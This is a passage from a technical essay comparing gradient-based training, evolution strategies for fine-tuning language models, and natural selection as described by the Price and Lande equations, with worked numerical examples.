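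*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* objects that population size corresponds to inverse temperature only while the environment is fixed. It also compares the model to an ideal gas, on the grounds that the model ignores interactions between mutations. The model is more general than this comparison implies, since *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* allows any fitness function of the whole genotype, including one in which mutations interact.

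The theory requires each genotype's fitness to stay the same whatever other genotypes are present. If genotypes beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, a population would jump round the cycle more often in one direction than in the other, so changes in opposite directions would not balance. There would also be no constant fitness values f_i from which to calculate free fitness.

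## How gradient-based and gradient-free methods differ

Two search methods can optimise the same objective using very different information about it. How much the difference matters depends on how much computation a gradient takes and how well a search can do without one. Neural networks are useful for studying this because researchers can train the same network with either kind of method. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is a search for parameter values that make it perform well on a task.

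### The cost of a gradient

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, works backwards through the steps of a calculation. Suppose f = (xy + z)², with x = 2, y = 3 and z = 1. A computer multiplies to get 6, adds to get 7 and squares to get 49. To find the slopes, it starts from the last step, where the slope of the square at 7 is 2 × 7 = 14. A unit of z adds 1 to the sum, so the slope for z is also 14. A unit of x adds 3, which gives a slope of 14 × 3 = 42, and a unit of y adds 2, which gives 14 × 2 = 28. Calculating f takes three operations, and finding all three slopes takes three more multiplications.

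Computing the whole gradient this way takes a small constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate f once, whether f has three variables or three billion. This is because each elementary step has only one or two inputs, so going back through it takes a few operations at most. *EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation for a training step at two to three times that of running the network forwards, and the memory for parameters, gradients and the optimiser's records at three to eight times that of the parameters alone.

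Backpropagation requires a known formula for the objective function, because it works through the formula's steps. It can't be applied to a wind tunnel test, which returns only a score. The formula must also be differentiable. The number of exam questions that a language model answers correctly is not a differentiable function of its parameters. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the number the same and occasionally makes it jump, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

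The simplest alternative is finite differences, which changes one variable at a time. On the hill h = 100 − x² − y² from the first section, raising x from 3 to 3.01 at the point (3, 4) lowers the height from 75 to 74.9399. The estimated slope is therefore −6.01, close to the true value of −6. Estimating the slope in y as well takes a third evaluation, and a function of d variables needs d + 1. For a language model with seven billion parameters, a single gradient would take seven billion and one evaluations, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of about three.

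### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy changes all the variables at once. From a parent m it makes offspring m + s·e, where e is a noise vector of independent standard normal random numbers and s sets the scale. It scores the offspring and moves the parent by a weighted average of their noise vectors, with larger weights for better scores.

The weights come from a change of objective. Instead of the parent's own score f(m), the method tries to raise the average score of the cloud of possible offspring, J(m) = E[f(m + s·e)]. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive its gradient in three steps:

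1. J is the sum, over all points x, of f(x) times the probability density p(x) of an offspring landing there.
2. Moving the parent changes p(x) but not f(x). The density is proportional to exp(−|x − m|²/2s²), so its gradient with respect to m is p(x)(x − m)/s².
3. Since x − m = s·e, the gradient of J is E[f(m + s·e)·e]/s.

The result contains scores and noise but no slopes of f, so it can be estimated by averaging over a sample of offspring. A common variant uses symmetric pairs, m + s·e and m − s·e, and multiplies e by the difference between their scores divided by 2s. This keeps the average the same but cancels out the parent's score, which contains no information about direction.

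J, the average of f over a parent's offspring, is smoother than f itself. Suppose f is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. At x = −1 the slope of f is zero, so a gradient method has no direction to move in. But if the offspring are spread around the parent by Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 1, 16% of them land where f is 1, and J has a slope of 0.24 at x = −1. An evolution strategy can therefore make progress on a function made of flat steps. If f is linear or quadratic, J and f have the same gradient. For other smooth functions the two gradients agree when the noise is small, but this is harder to achieve when the number of dimensions d is large, because the noise vector has a length of about s√d. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the gradients converge as d grows if s shrinks faster than 1/√d.

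### How the error grows with the number of variables

A linear function shows how noisy the estimate is. If f has gradient g, one symmetric pair gives the estimate (g·e)e. We can choose the axes so that g has length 1 and lies along the first of them. The estimate is then e₁ times the vector e, and its squared length is e₁²(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²). The first term averages 3 and each of the other d − 1 terms averages 1, which makes d + 2. Subtracting the squared length of g leaves a mean squared error of d + 1, and averaging n pairs divides it by n:

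relative squared error = (d + 1)/n.

With two variables and 30 pairs of evaluations, the squared error in the estimated gradient is 10% of the gradient's squared length. With seven billion variables and 30 pairs, it is about 230 million times the squared length, so the error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. With d variables, reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take d + 1 pairs, which is more evaluations than finite differences need to get the gradient exactly.

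Such an estimate can still be useful. On a linear function, a step along it never lowers the score, because the error points sideways and moving sideways doesn't change the score. On a dome that curves equally in every direction, sideways movement lowers the score, so the search has to take shorter steps. With the best step size, its average gain per step is n/(n + d + 1) of the gain from one step with the exact gradient. With a single pair, the search therefore progresses about d times more slowly.

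General theorems give a similar slowdown. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in 2017 that random searches of this kind usually need at most d times as many steps as gradient methods on convex functions. John Duchi and colleagues proved in 2015 that, with two function evaluations per step, the error after a given number of steps is at most about √d times that of stochastic gradient methods. Since the error falls as the inverse square root of the number of steps, matching the accuracy of those methods takes up to d times as many steps. They also proved that no method limited to such evaluations can do much better in the worst case.

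Many functions are easier to optimise than the worst case. If the dome curves in only k directions and is flat in the rest, sideways movement loses height only in those k directions, and the fraction becomes n/(n + k + 1). With 30 pairs and 30 curved directions, a step gains about half as much as an exact gradient step, however many flat directions there are.

### Searches that use only ranks

Some evolution strategies need only a ranking of candidates, not their scores. In the earliest version, which Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, one parent produces one offspring and the better of the two survives. Later versions rank a population and give each offspring a weight that depends only on its rank.

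The best-known method of this kind is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Its cloud of offspring can be any ellipsoid, and at each step it does the following:

- It draws a population from the cloud, ranks it and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better offspring.
- It stretches the cloud along directions in which recent moves succeeded and lets it shrink in the others.
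- It enlarges the cloud if successive moves of the centre point the same way, and shrinks it if they cancel out.

On a long, narrow ridge, the cloud becomes long and narrow too, so CMA-ES picks up information about the shape of the landscape even though it receives only ranks. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) describes the movement of the centre as a natural-gradient step on a rank-based version of the objective. The natural gradient is the steepest direction when we measure the distance between two clouds as probability distributions rather than between their centres. For a cloud of fixed shape, it is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the cloud's covariance matrix, which favours directions in which the cloud is already wide.

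The matrix also limits CMA-ES, because for d variables it contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, or about 1.3 million for 1,600 variables. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier attempts to tune language models with CMA-ES, one on 325 parameters and the other on up to 1,600. Experiments that tune every parameter of a large network generally use a round cloud of fixed size instead.

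### Three senses of using gradient information

A search is called "gradient-free" if it isn't given a gradient, but it may still follow one. "Using gradient information" can mean three things.

- **Receiving the gradient.** Backpropagation supplies it from the formula. Stochastic gradient descent belongs here too. Its gradient is inexact because it comes from a random sample of the data, but the search doesn't have to discover each parameter's slope by trial.
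- **Estimating the gradient from scores.** Finite differences and evolution strategies calculate a vector that approximates the gradient, or at least equals it on average. The user can pass this vector to other software. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, feed theirs to Adam, an optimiser that people normally use with backpropagation.
- **Moving along the gradient on average, without estimating it.** The random-step search of the first section keeps a step only if it leads higher. On a linear slope it keeps half of its steps, and their sideways parts cancel on average, so the average move points straight uphill. If the steps are Gaussian with scale s, that move is 0.4s per trial, however steep the slope is.

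The random-step search stores only its current position, so no one could read the slopes from it. Its average path can still resemble that of gradient ascent. If evolving populations follow a gradient, they presumably do so in this sense, since nothing in them computes the slopes.

The second and third senses can be hard to distinguish. An evolution strategy with 30 offspring and billions of parameters does calculate an estimate of the gradient, but the estimate is nearly all error and gives almost no information about the slope for any particular parameter. The strategy works because of the cumulative effect of its moves.

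### Evolution strategies on neural networks

Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI brought evolution strategies to deep learning in 2017. Their networks did about as well at Atari games and simulated movement as networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and uses backpropagation to make the successful ones more likely. The method suited large groups of computers because each machine could regenerate the others' noise from shared random seeds, so the machines had to exchange only scores. The networks were small by today's standards, with a few million parameters at most. The populations were large, though later papers disagree about their size. Qiu and colleagues give 10,000, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440. In the same year, other researchers used evolution strategies to train an image classifier with about three million parameters and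 found that a large enough population could approximate the performance of stochastic gradient descent.

Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30, although the results above suggested that a model with billions of parameters would need an enormous one. They tuned every parameter of seven language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 100, 50, 6 and 3 can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared their evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, the two main reinforcement learning methods for language models, and allowed every method the same number of puzzle attempts. They tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO separately for each model, but used the same settings for all the evolution strategy runs.

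| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (30 responses per puzzle) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Average gain, all seven models | | 17.9 points | 21.4 points | 36.4 points |

Like the evolution strategy, PPO and GRPO had to estimate the gradient in this experiment rather than compute it exactly, because whether a puzzle answer is right is not differentiable. They sample several responses, score them and use backpropagation to raise the probability of the better ones. The experiment therefore compares noise in the parameters, which the evolution strategy varies, with noise in the words, which PPO and GRPO vary.

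The gap is smaller in later comparisons. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 200 examples of each of four tasks, again with a population of 30. After 300 steps, the evolution strategy beat GRPO by 78.6% to 74.5% on Countdown, 74.0% to 68.8% on mathematics, 76.5% to 74.9% on chemistry and 88.1% to 86.6% on yes-or-no reading questions.

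In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, using either GRPO or an evolution strategy with the same amount of computation, and tested it on six benchmarks. GRPO raised the average accuracy of a single answer from 44.1% to 47.1%, and the evolution strategy raised it to 45.9%. But the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right fell from 78.6% to 77.0% under GRPO and rose to 80.4% under the evolution strategy. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters, with the evolution strategy typically ahead once a model had more than two attempts at each problem. GRPO seems to concentrate a model on the answers it was already likely to give, while the evolution strategy leaves more variety.

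Evolution strategies can also use rewards that are hard to use with backpropagation. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a trivia question and then asked it, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies together, and backpropagation can't run from one conversation to the other. In a three-billion-parameter model, training raised a measure of how well the second reply predicted whether the first was correct from 0.29 to 1.02. On this measure, 0 is chance and 1 is moderate.

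### Why thirty offspring can tune billions of parameters

The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning resembles the dome with only a few curved directions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) had already shown that adjusting a small number of combinations of parameters can work as well as adjusting every parameter. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, where a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters. In both cases, the models had already had their main training, which puts them close to many good solutions.

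The paths of the parameters support this explanation. Hoy and colleagues found that their evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, and in an almost perpendicular direction. If the movement were pure noise, its squared length would be α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of steps and N the population size. With their settings (α = 0.00075, four billion parameters and 30 offspring), the formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 steps and 173.2 after 400, close to the measured 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all of the movement was a random walk, yet the model learned its tasks, so most directions must have very little effect on task performance.

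Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They perturbed each model at random many times and measured how much the best of N perturbations improved its score. The best of a sample always improves more slowly as the sample grows, so the gains were expected to level off for every model. If useful directions became rarer as models grew, the gains would level off at a larger N for larger models, but they levelled off at an N of about 30 to 40 for every size.

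However, a parent can improve even when none of its offspring outperform it. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, scoring the parent as well as its offspring at every step. At first, many of the offspring beat their parent. Partway through training, none of the 30 offspring did, but the parent kept improving.

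The distances explain how this can happen. With their settings (s = 0.001 and α = 0.0005), each offspring lies about 84 units from the parent, but the parent then moves only 7.6 units. The penalty from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the parent's move incurs about 1/120 of an offspring's penalty. In so many dimensions, all the offspring lie at almost exactly the same distance from the parent, and their penalties are similar if enough directions are curved. The program removes the shared part of the penalty when it subtracts the average score, and the remaining differences partly reflect the slope. On a linear slope, a typical offspring lies 0.001 units uphill or downhill of the parent. The weighted average moves the parent 0.0005 units uphill on average, and about 15,000 times as far sideways.

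Smaller perturbations produced better offspring but slower learning, because random irregularities in the score obscured the differences due to slope. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the parent towards only the best of the 30 offspring, with the step scaled down to the usual length. This improved the parent, but less than the weighted average did. On a linear slope, the best of 30 random directions has an uphill part of about 2 for a sideways part of √d. The weighted average has an uphill part of √30, or about 5.5, for the same sideways part.

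*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares the two approaches on an artificial landscape with 128 parameters, some of which add ripples to the score. A genetic algorithm that keeps only its best offspring never found the peak when 32 or more parameters had ripples, because even its best offspring were worse than their parents. An evolution strategy found the peak in all 24 runs when every parameter had shallow ripples, and in 18 of 24 when the ripples were twice as deep. A larger population barely helped the genetic algorithm.

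Larger models may need smaller populations. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 16 and 64 on school mathematics problems. With the smaller population, the reward was 3.5 points lower for a model with half a billion parameters, but only 0.3 points lower for one with three billion. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved several models with a population of just two, after switching off the usual rescaling of scores. Rescaling turns any two unequal scores into +1 and −1, so a difference of one correct answer counts as much as a difference of fifty.

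Some researchers think the random walk can do harm. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that an update made up mostly of irrelevant movement can destabilise training, and proposes searching only a small space built from directions already known to help. When Liang and colleagues kept the settings fixed, rewards rose, peaked and then fell. They attribute this to noise building up in nearly flat directions, though GRPO showed a similar pattern. Directions that are flat for one task may also matter for another. After Hoy and colleagues trained their model on all four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas training with GRPO raised it to 78.3%. Ba and colleagues found little forgetting in their runs, so the damage seems to depend on the tasks and settings.

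### Where backpropagation keeps its advantage

Backpropagation is hardest to beat in pretraining, when a language model starts from random parameters and learns to predict text. The objective is differentiable, every character or word provides feedback, and the parameters don't start near a good solution.

Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to pretrain a small language model, with populations of 2 to 1,048,576. They made this practical by building each perturbation from a few short lists of random numbers instead of drawing a separate number for every parameter. A population of two did much worse than the larger ones. The largest reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But it used about 180 times as many hours of computing, and the two networks had different designs, so the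 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The experiment is better evidence that extra computation can partly make up for limited data than that evolution strategies are a computationally efficient way to pretrain.

Liu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters using a population of only 30. The prediction error fell steadily, and the models with at least four billion parameters used less than a quarter of the memory backpropagation would have needed. But they did not report how far backpropagation would have reduced the error, so the result shows that such a search can reduce the error, not that it is competitive with backpropagation.

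Backpropagation also has an advantage in fine-tuning when the training data include the correct answers, because the objective is then differentiable. Wang, Chen and Tang note in *CurvZO* that gradient-free methods save memory on such tasks but typically converge slowly or unstably because their estimates are noisy. Gradient-free methods can still be the better choice when memory is limited. Sarkar and colleagues used one to tune a 14-billion-parameter model on hardware without enough memory for GRPO with Adam, and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

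## How selection in a varied population follows the slope of fitness

Selection can follow the slope of fitness without a formula to differentiate, because the members of a population differ in their traits and in their reproductive success. If taller plants leave more seeds, the next generation tends to be taller. The gain depends on how much the plants vary in height and how steeply seed number rises with height. George Price published the exact relationship in 1970.

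### The Price equation

The derivation, which Gardner (2020) sets out in *Price's equation made clear*, needs only definitions. Parent i makes up a share q_i of its generation and has a trait value z_i, and its offspring make up a share q_i′ of the next. The parent's relative fitness is w_i = q_i′/q_i, which averages 1 over the population. Its offspring have an average trait value of z_i + Δz_i. The change in the population's mean trait is therefore

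Δz̄ = Σ q_i w_i(z_i + Δz_i) − Σ q_i z_i = [Σ q_i w_i z_i − Σ q_i z_i] + Σ q_i w_i Δz_i.

Since the mean of w is 1, the bracket is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, which is a covariance:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of transmission, which matters when offspring differ systematically from their parents, for example because mutation tends to change the trait in one direction.

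A least-squares line fitted to fitness against the trait has slope β = Cov(w, z)/Var(z), so the selection term is the variance of the trait multiplied by this slope. An example with four individuals illustrates this.

| Trait value | Relative fitness | Fitness on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.75 |

The mean trait value is 2.5, the variance is 1.25 and the slope is 0.5, so selection should raise the mean by 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, to 3.125. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, counting them directly gives the same mean, (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/4 = 3.125. If offspring are only half as far from 2.5 as their parents, the transmission term is −0.3125, which cancels half of the gain.

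The equation gives the exact change in the mean even though none of the four individuals lies on the line. As Gardner stresses, it does not assume that fitness rises in a straight line. The least-squares slope leaves the errors uncorrelated with the trait, so they have no effect on this change.

The equation is exact because it is an identity, which also limits its use. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) points out that the covariance may change in the next generation. In the example, if the four types keep the same ratios of fitness, the variance falls to 1.11 and the slope to 0.42, so the second step is only 0.47. We can't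 calculate those figures from the first generation's variance and slope alone.

The equation doesn't separate selection from luck either, if w counts actual offspring. Four equally capable individuals might leave offspring in these proportions by chance, and the fitted slope would still be 0.5. To remove drift, Gardner replaces actual reproductive success with expected success, as the propensity interpretation does.

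### Several traits at once

Russell Lande extended this reasoning to several traits in the 1970s. His equation is

Δz̄ = Gβ,

where Δz̄ is now a list of changes, one for each trait. The list β contains the selection gradients, which are the slopes of relative fitness on each trait with the other measured traits held fixed. The matrix G describes heritable variation. Its diagonal entries are the traits' additive genetic variances, and its other entries are the genetic covariances between pairs of traits, which arise when the same genes affect both.

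For example, suppose that plants vary in height and flower size, each with a genetic variance of 1, and that the covariance is 0.8 because many genes enlarge the whole plant. Pollinators favour tall plants, but large flowers are costly. The selection gradients are 0.2 for height and −0.1 for flower size. Lande's equation then predicts the following changes:

- height: 1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = +0.12
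- flower size: 0.8 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = +0.06.

Flowers become larger, even though smaller flowers are better for a plant of any given height. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (2020), a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, separates such responses into a direct and an indirect part. In this example, the direct part for flower size is −0.1, and the indirect part, which comes from selection on height, is +0.16.

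On a graph of the two traits, the population moves at an angle of 53° to the direction in which fitness rises most steeply. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* (2014), which concerns wild red deer, describes G as both scaling and deflecting the response. The angle can't exceed 90°, because multiplying each trait's change by its slope and adding the results gives a variance, which is never negative. In the example, the sum is 0.12 × 0.2 − 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the genetic covariance were instead 1 and the slopes were 0.1 and −0.1, the direct and indirect parts of the response would cancel for both traits, and the population would not move.

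The slopes also depend on which traits the biologist measures. If all the variation in the example is heritable, someone who measured only flower size would find a slope of +0.06 instead of −0.1, because large flowers tend to grow on tall plants. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* (2023), traits in nature often fail to evolve as predicted, or evolve in the opposite direction, because of correlations with unmeasured traits. Similarly, in simulations in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), leaving out a term that the true model contains gives coefficients far from the true ones, while fitting a term that it lacks does little harm.

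Lande's equation can be written in terms of a gradient when the traits are normally distributed. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (2013) defines the selection gradient as the derivative of log mean fitness with respect to the mean trait. This is a slope on a landscape like Wright's, where each height is the mean fitness of a population. Evolution strategies climb a similar surface when they raise the average score of their offspring. Without normality, the response to selection need not be proportional to the difference that selection makes among the parents, as *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (2013) explains. Field biologists sometimes transform their data to make them closer to normal. *Loss of consumers constrains phenotypic evolution in the resulting food web* (2020), for example, takes the logarithm of clutch size before estimating selection on gall midges.

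### The steepest route between populations

Although the plants don't move in the direction of the selection gradient, they do take the steepest route uphill under a different measure of distance. The idea is easiest to see in a population made up of a few distinct types. Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, defines the squared length of a small change in the types' frequencies as

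Σ (dp_i)²/p_i.

Statisticians call this the Fisher information metric. It reflects how easily one could tell the old mixture from the new one using a random sample. In the earlier mixture of 90% type A, 9% type B and 1% type C, adding one percentage point to C doubles its share, while adding one point to B raises its share by only a ninth. The contributions to the squared length are 0.01²/0.01 = 0.01 for C and 0.01²/0.09 ≈ 0.0011 for B, so the change in C counts nine times as much.

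The steepest step is the one that raises mean fitness most for a given length. With constant fitnesses, we find it by maximising Σ f_i dp_i while keeping Σ (dp_i)²/p_i fixed and making the changes add up to zero. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives a step in which each dp_i is proportional to p_i(f_i − c) for some constant c. The changes add up to zero only if c is the mean fitness F, so the steepest step is proportional to p_i(f_i − F), as in the replicator equation. In this sense, Otwinowski and LaMont describe selection as following the natural gradient. The factor p_i also explains why the population at first gains more of B than of C, although C is fitter.

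When traits are normally distributed, as offspring are in an evolution strategy, the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix, so it has the same form as Lande's equation.

The result doesn't extend to every kind of frequency dependence. The theorem that Jaćimović states requires each type's fitness to be the slope of one common function with respect to that type's frequency, which again excludes rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, each step is the steepest one for mean fitness only if we hold the current payoffs fixed, and so count only the partial change that Fisher's theorem describes. Baez proves that the variance in fitness determines the population's speed in the Fisher metric even when fitnesses depend on the numbers of every type, so a population can move quickly in that metric without climbing the slope of any function.

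### Strong selection and Newton's method

Newton's method reaches the top of a quadratic hill in one step, and Otwinowski and LaMont show that prolonged selection does something similar. Suppose that a trait starts with a normal distribution of variance V, and that the growth rate of a type is a quadratic function of its trait, with slope g at the starting mean and curvature c. After time t, the mean has moved by

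g/(1/(tV) + c).

When t is small, this is about tVg, a step along the slope. As t grows, the value approaches g/c, Newton's step. For example, suppose the mean starts at 0, the best trait value is 2, and V and c are both 1, so g is 2.

| Time | Mean trait | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.01 |

Curvature affects the population's path by changing how quickly variation is lost, without anything in the population calculating a second derivative. With several traits, selection removes variance fastest in the directions where fitness curves most, so the population later moves relatively faster in the flatter directions. Variance can't become negative, which keeps the population from heading towards a saddle point, a flat spot that is a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another. Newton's method can end up at such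 a point.

As Otwinowski and LaMont acknowledge, selection stops resembling a Newton step when the population contains only a limited number of variants. Selection alone can't move the mean past the most extreme individual present. If the best trait value were 10 instead of 2, the formula would still predict that the mean reaches it. But among 100 individuals from the starting distribution, the largest value is typically about 2.5, and we would need about 10²³ individuals to expect even one with a value of at least 10.

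### Frank's force–metric–bias law

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, extends the comparison to most learning algorithms. He writes any change in a list of traits or parameters θ as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is usually a slope of performance. The metric M is a matrix that rescales f and changes its direction. The bias b includes other systematic changes, such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Frank derives Mf and b from the Price equation, then adds the noise. The equation's selection term becomes Mf, with M as the covariance matrix of the traits and f as the regression slopes, and its transmission term becomes b. To include algorithms that update a single list of parameters, he lets the population shrink towards a point. The regression slopes then become ordinary gradients, and M can come from a source other than population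 variance.

| Process | Force | Metric | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | regression slopes of fitness | covariance of the traits | biased transmission, drift |
| Gradient ascent | gradient at one point | a step size | none |
| Newton's method | gradient at one point | inverse of the curvature | none |
| Adam | gradient on a sample of data | scaling based on past gradients | momentum, sampling noise |
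| CMA-ES | estimate from ranked candidates | covariance that the program adjusts | sampling noise |

As the table shows, a programmer can choose the metric, but a population has to use whatever heritable variation it contains. Frank notes that strong selection reduces variation in the direction it acts, which slows further movement until mutation restores it. CMA-ES (the evolution strategy that learns the shape of its distribution of candidates) avoids this slowdown by maintaining its variance.

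However, Frank says that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis". It is a way of dividing up a change, and whatever doesn't fit into Mf goes into b or ξ. The law holds as well for a population whose fitness is falling because of mutation as for one whose fitness is rising, so it can't be evidence that selection resembles gradient descent more than some other process does. Frank also distinguishes between describing a change and deducing it. In the descriptive use of the Price equation, we calculate fitness from the old and new frequencies, whereas gradient descent starts with an objective and calculates the next step.

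In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank compares selection with backpropagation, because both assign credit for success to the underlying genes or parameters. Backpropagation does this by multiplying the known slopes of every intermediate step, while selection acts on the final result. When selection favours height, an allele that usually occurs in tall plants can therefore spread even if it has no effect on height. Frank acknowledges that a regression by itself only describes a change, and that explaining its cause requires further assumptions.

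### Grimmer's lineages

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer tries to establish more than a common notation. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, starts with a model of an evolving population and derives the update rules of several optimisers from it. The derivation has four steps:

1. In each generation, selection multiplies the number of individuals of each genotype by that genotype's fitness. Mutation then adds a random normal change with variance μ² to every gene, where a gene can take any numerical value.
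2. We can divide the population into groups in any way we like and follow each separately. If we weight each group by the growth it has accumulated, the groups add up to the original population.
3. If a group has a narrow normal distribution with variance V, selection moves its mean by V times the gradient of log fitness, and mutation raises its variance to V + μ².
4. To keep the group narrow, we pick a random subgroup with a smaller variance and follow only that. The subgroup's mean differs from the group's by a random amount, whose variance is exactly the amount of variance removed.

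For example, let V be 0.04, μ² be 0.01 and the slope of log fitness be 0.5. Selection moves the mean by 0.02, and mutation raises the variance to 0.05. To bring the variance back to 0.04, we choose a subgroup whose mean differs from the population's by a random amount with variance 0.01, or typically about 0.1. This random step is typically five times the size of the selective one, but over 100 generations the selective steps add up to 2 and the random ones typically add up to about 1.

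Apart from the added noise, this is gradient ascent with a step size equal to the variance. It becomes stochastic gradient ascent if the environment varies between generations, much as the data sample does between training steps. When the group is wide enough for curvature to matter, step 3 becomes a cautious version of Newton's method. Grimmer can reproduce many other optimisers by choosing subgroups that are long in some directions and narrow in others. Adam needs a modification, because its momentum can move the parameters when the gradient is zero, whereas a population in that position can only drift. Grimmer's version uses past gradients to stretch the group in the direction of earlier progress, which speeds up movement only if there is still a slope.

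Because we can choose the subgroups freely, the result is less informative about populations than it first appears. Nothing in nature divides a population into groups shaped like the inverse of the fitness landscape's curvature. Grimmer replies that the groups are real sets of individuals, and that the lineages which climb fastest contribute most to the later population. But he also describes an extreme case in which every group is a single individual, so each lineage is a pure random walk and all the selection appears in the weights. The same population can therefore be divided into lineages that look like Newton's method or lineages that look like random walks, which means the optimiser's name describes the lineage we chose to follow rather than a procedure that the population carries out.

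### Whether selection computes gradients

The selection term of the Price equation always contains a slope, so Grimmer is right in a limited sense that fitness gradients are "what selection implicitly and automatically computes". But this is a regression slope, which isn't generally a derivative. Suppose that individuals with trait values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have relative fitnesses of 0.2, 1.2, 0.6 and 2. The regression slope is +0.48, and selection raises the mean from 2.5 to 3.1. Yet fitness falls between 2 and 3, so gradient ascent from 2.5 would lower the trait value, as would selection in a population of only the two middle types. The regression slope and the derivative agree reliably only when the population is narrow compared with the features of the landscape, a condition that Frank and Grimmer both state. The difference can help a broad population cross a dip in fitness that would stop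 gradient ascent.

Selection also provides no information about directions in which the population doesn't vary. In Grimmer's model, the immediate offspring of a single founder have the founder's genotype on average, however steep the landscape is. With a mutation variance of 0.01 and a slope of 0.5, the mean moves by 0.005 in the next generation, then by 0.010 and 0.015 in the two after that, as mutations accumulate, whereas gradient ascent could take a full step at once. Grimmer also imagines a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors, zero in the walls and higher outside. Far from the exit, no difference in fitness between positions in the corridors indicates which way to go. Mutation spreads the population along the corridors, and selection favours the route out only once some individuals have reached the exit.

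The derivation assumes asexual reproduction, because groups that interbreed can't be followed separately and then added together. It also assumes that a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on how common the others are, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma and most other social interactions. The more basic result doesn't need these assumptions. Lande's equation applies to sexual species, and the Price equation holds whatever fitness depends on. The assumptions are needed for the further claim that a lineage can follow a particular optimiser for many generations.

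The published pseudocode for Grimmer's simulations sets the force equal to the exact gradient of log fitness at the lineage's mean, so the simulations don't test whether a population could infer that gradient from the births and deaths of individuals. One test uses a narrow, curved ridge leading to a peak. Plain gradient ascent with noise wandered almost at random, because the sharp curvature required a variance of about 0.000003, far below the mutation variance of 0.0001. The modified Adam passed the test, which shows that the modification didn't ruin Adam.

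Using the exact gradient is legitimate as a limit, since in an infinite, narrow population the regression slope equals it. A finite population adds sampling error. Suppose that N individuals vary independently in d traits, each with variance V, and that the gradient of log fitness is g. Selection moves the mean by Vg, while the random choice of N survivors adds an error with variance of about V/N in each trait. The squared error, as a fraction of the squared selective move, is therefore

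d/(N × V|g|²),

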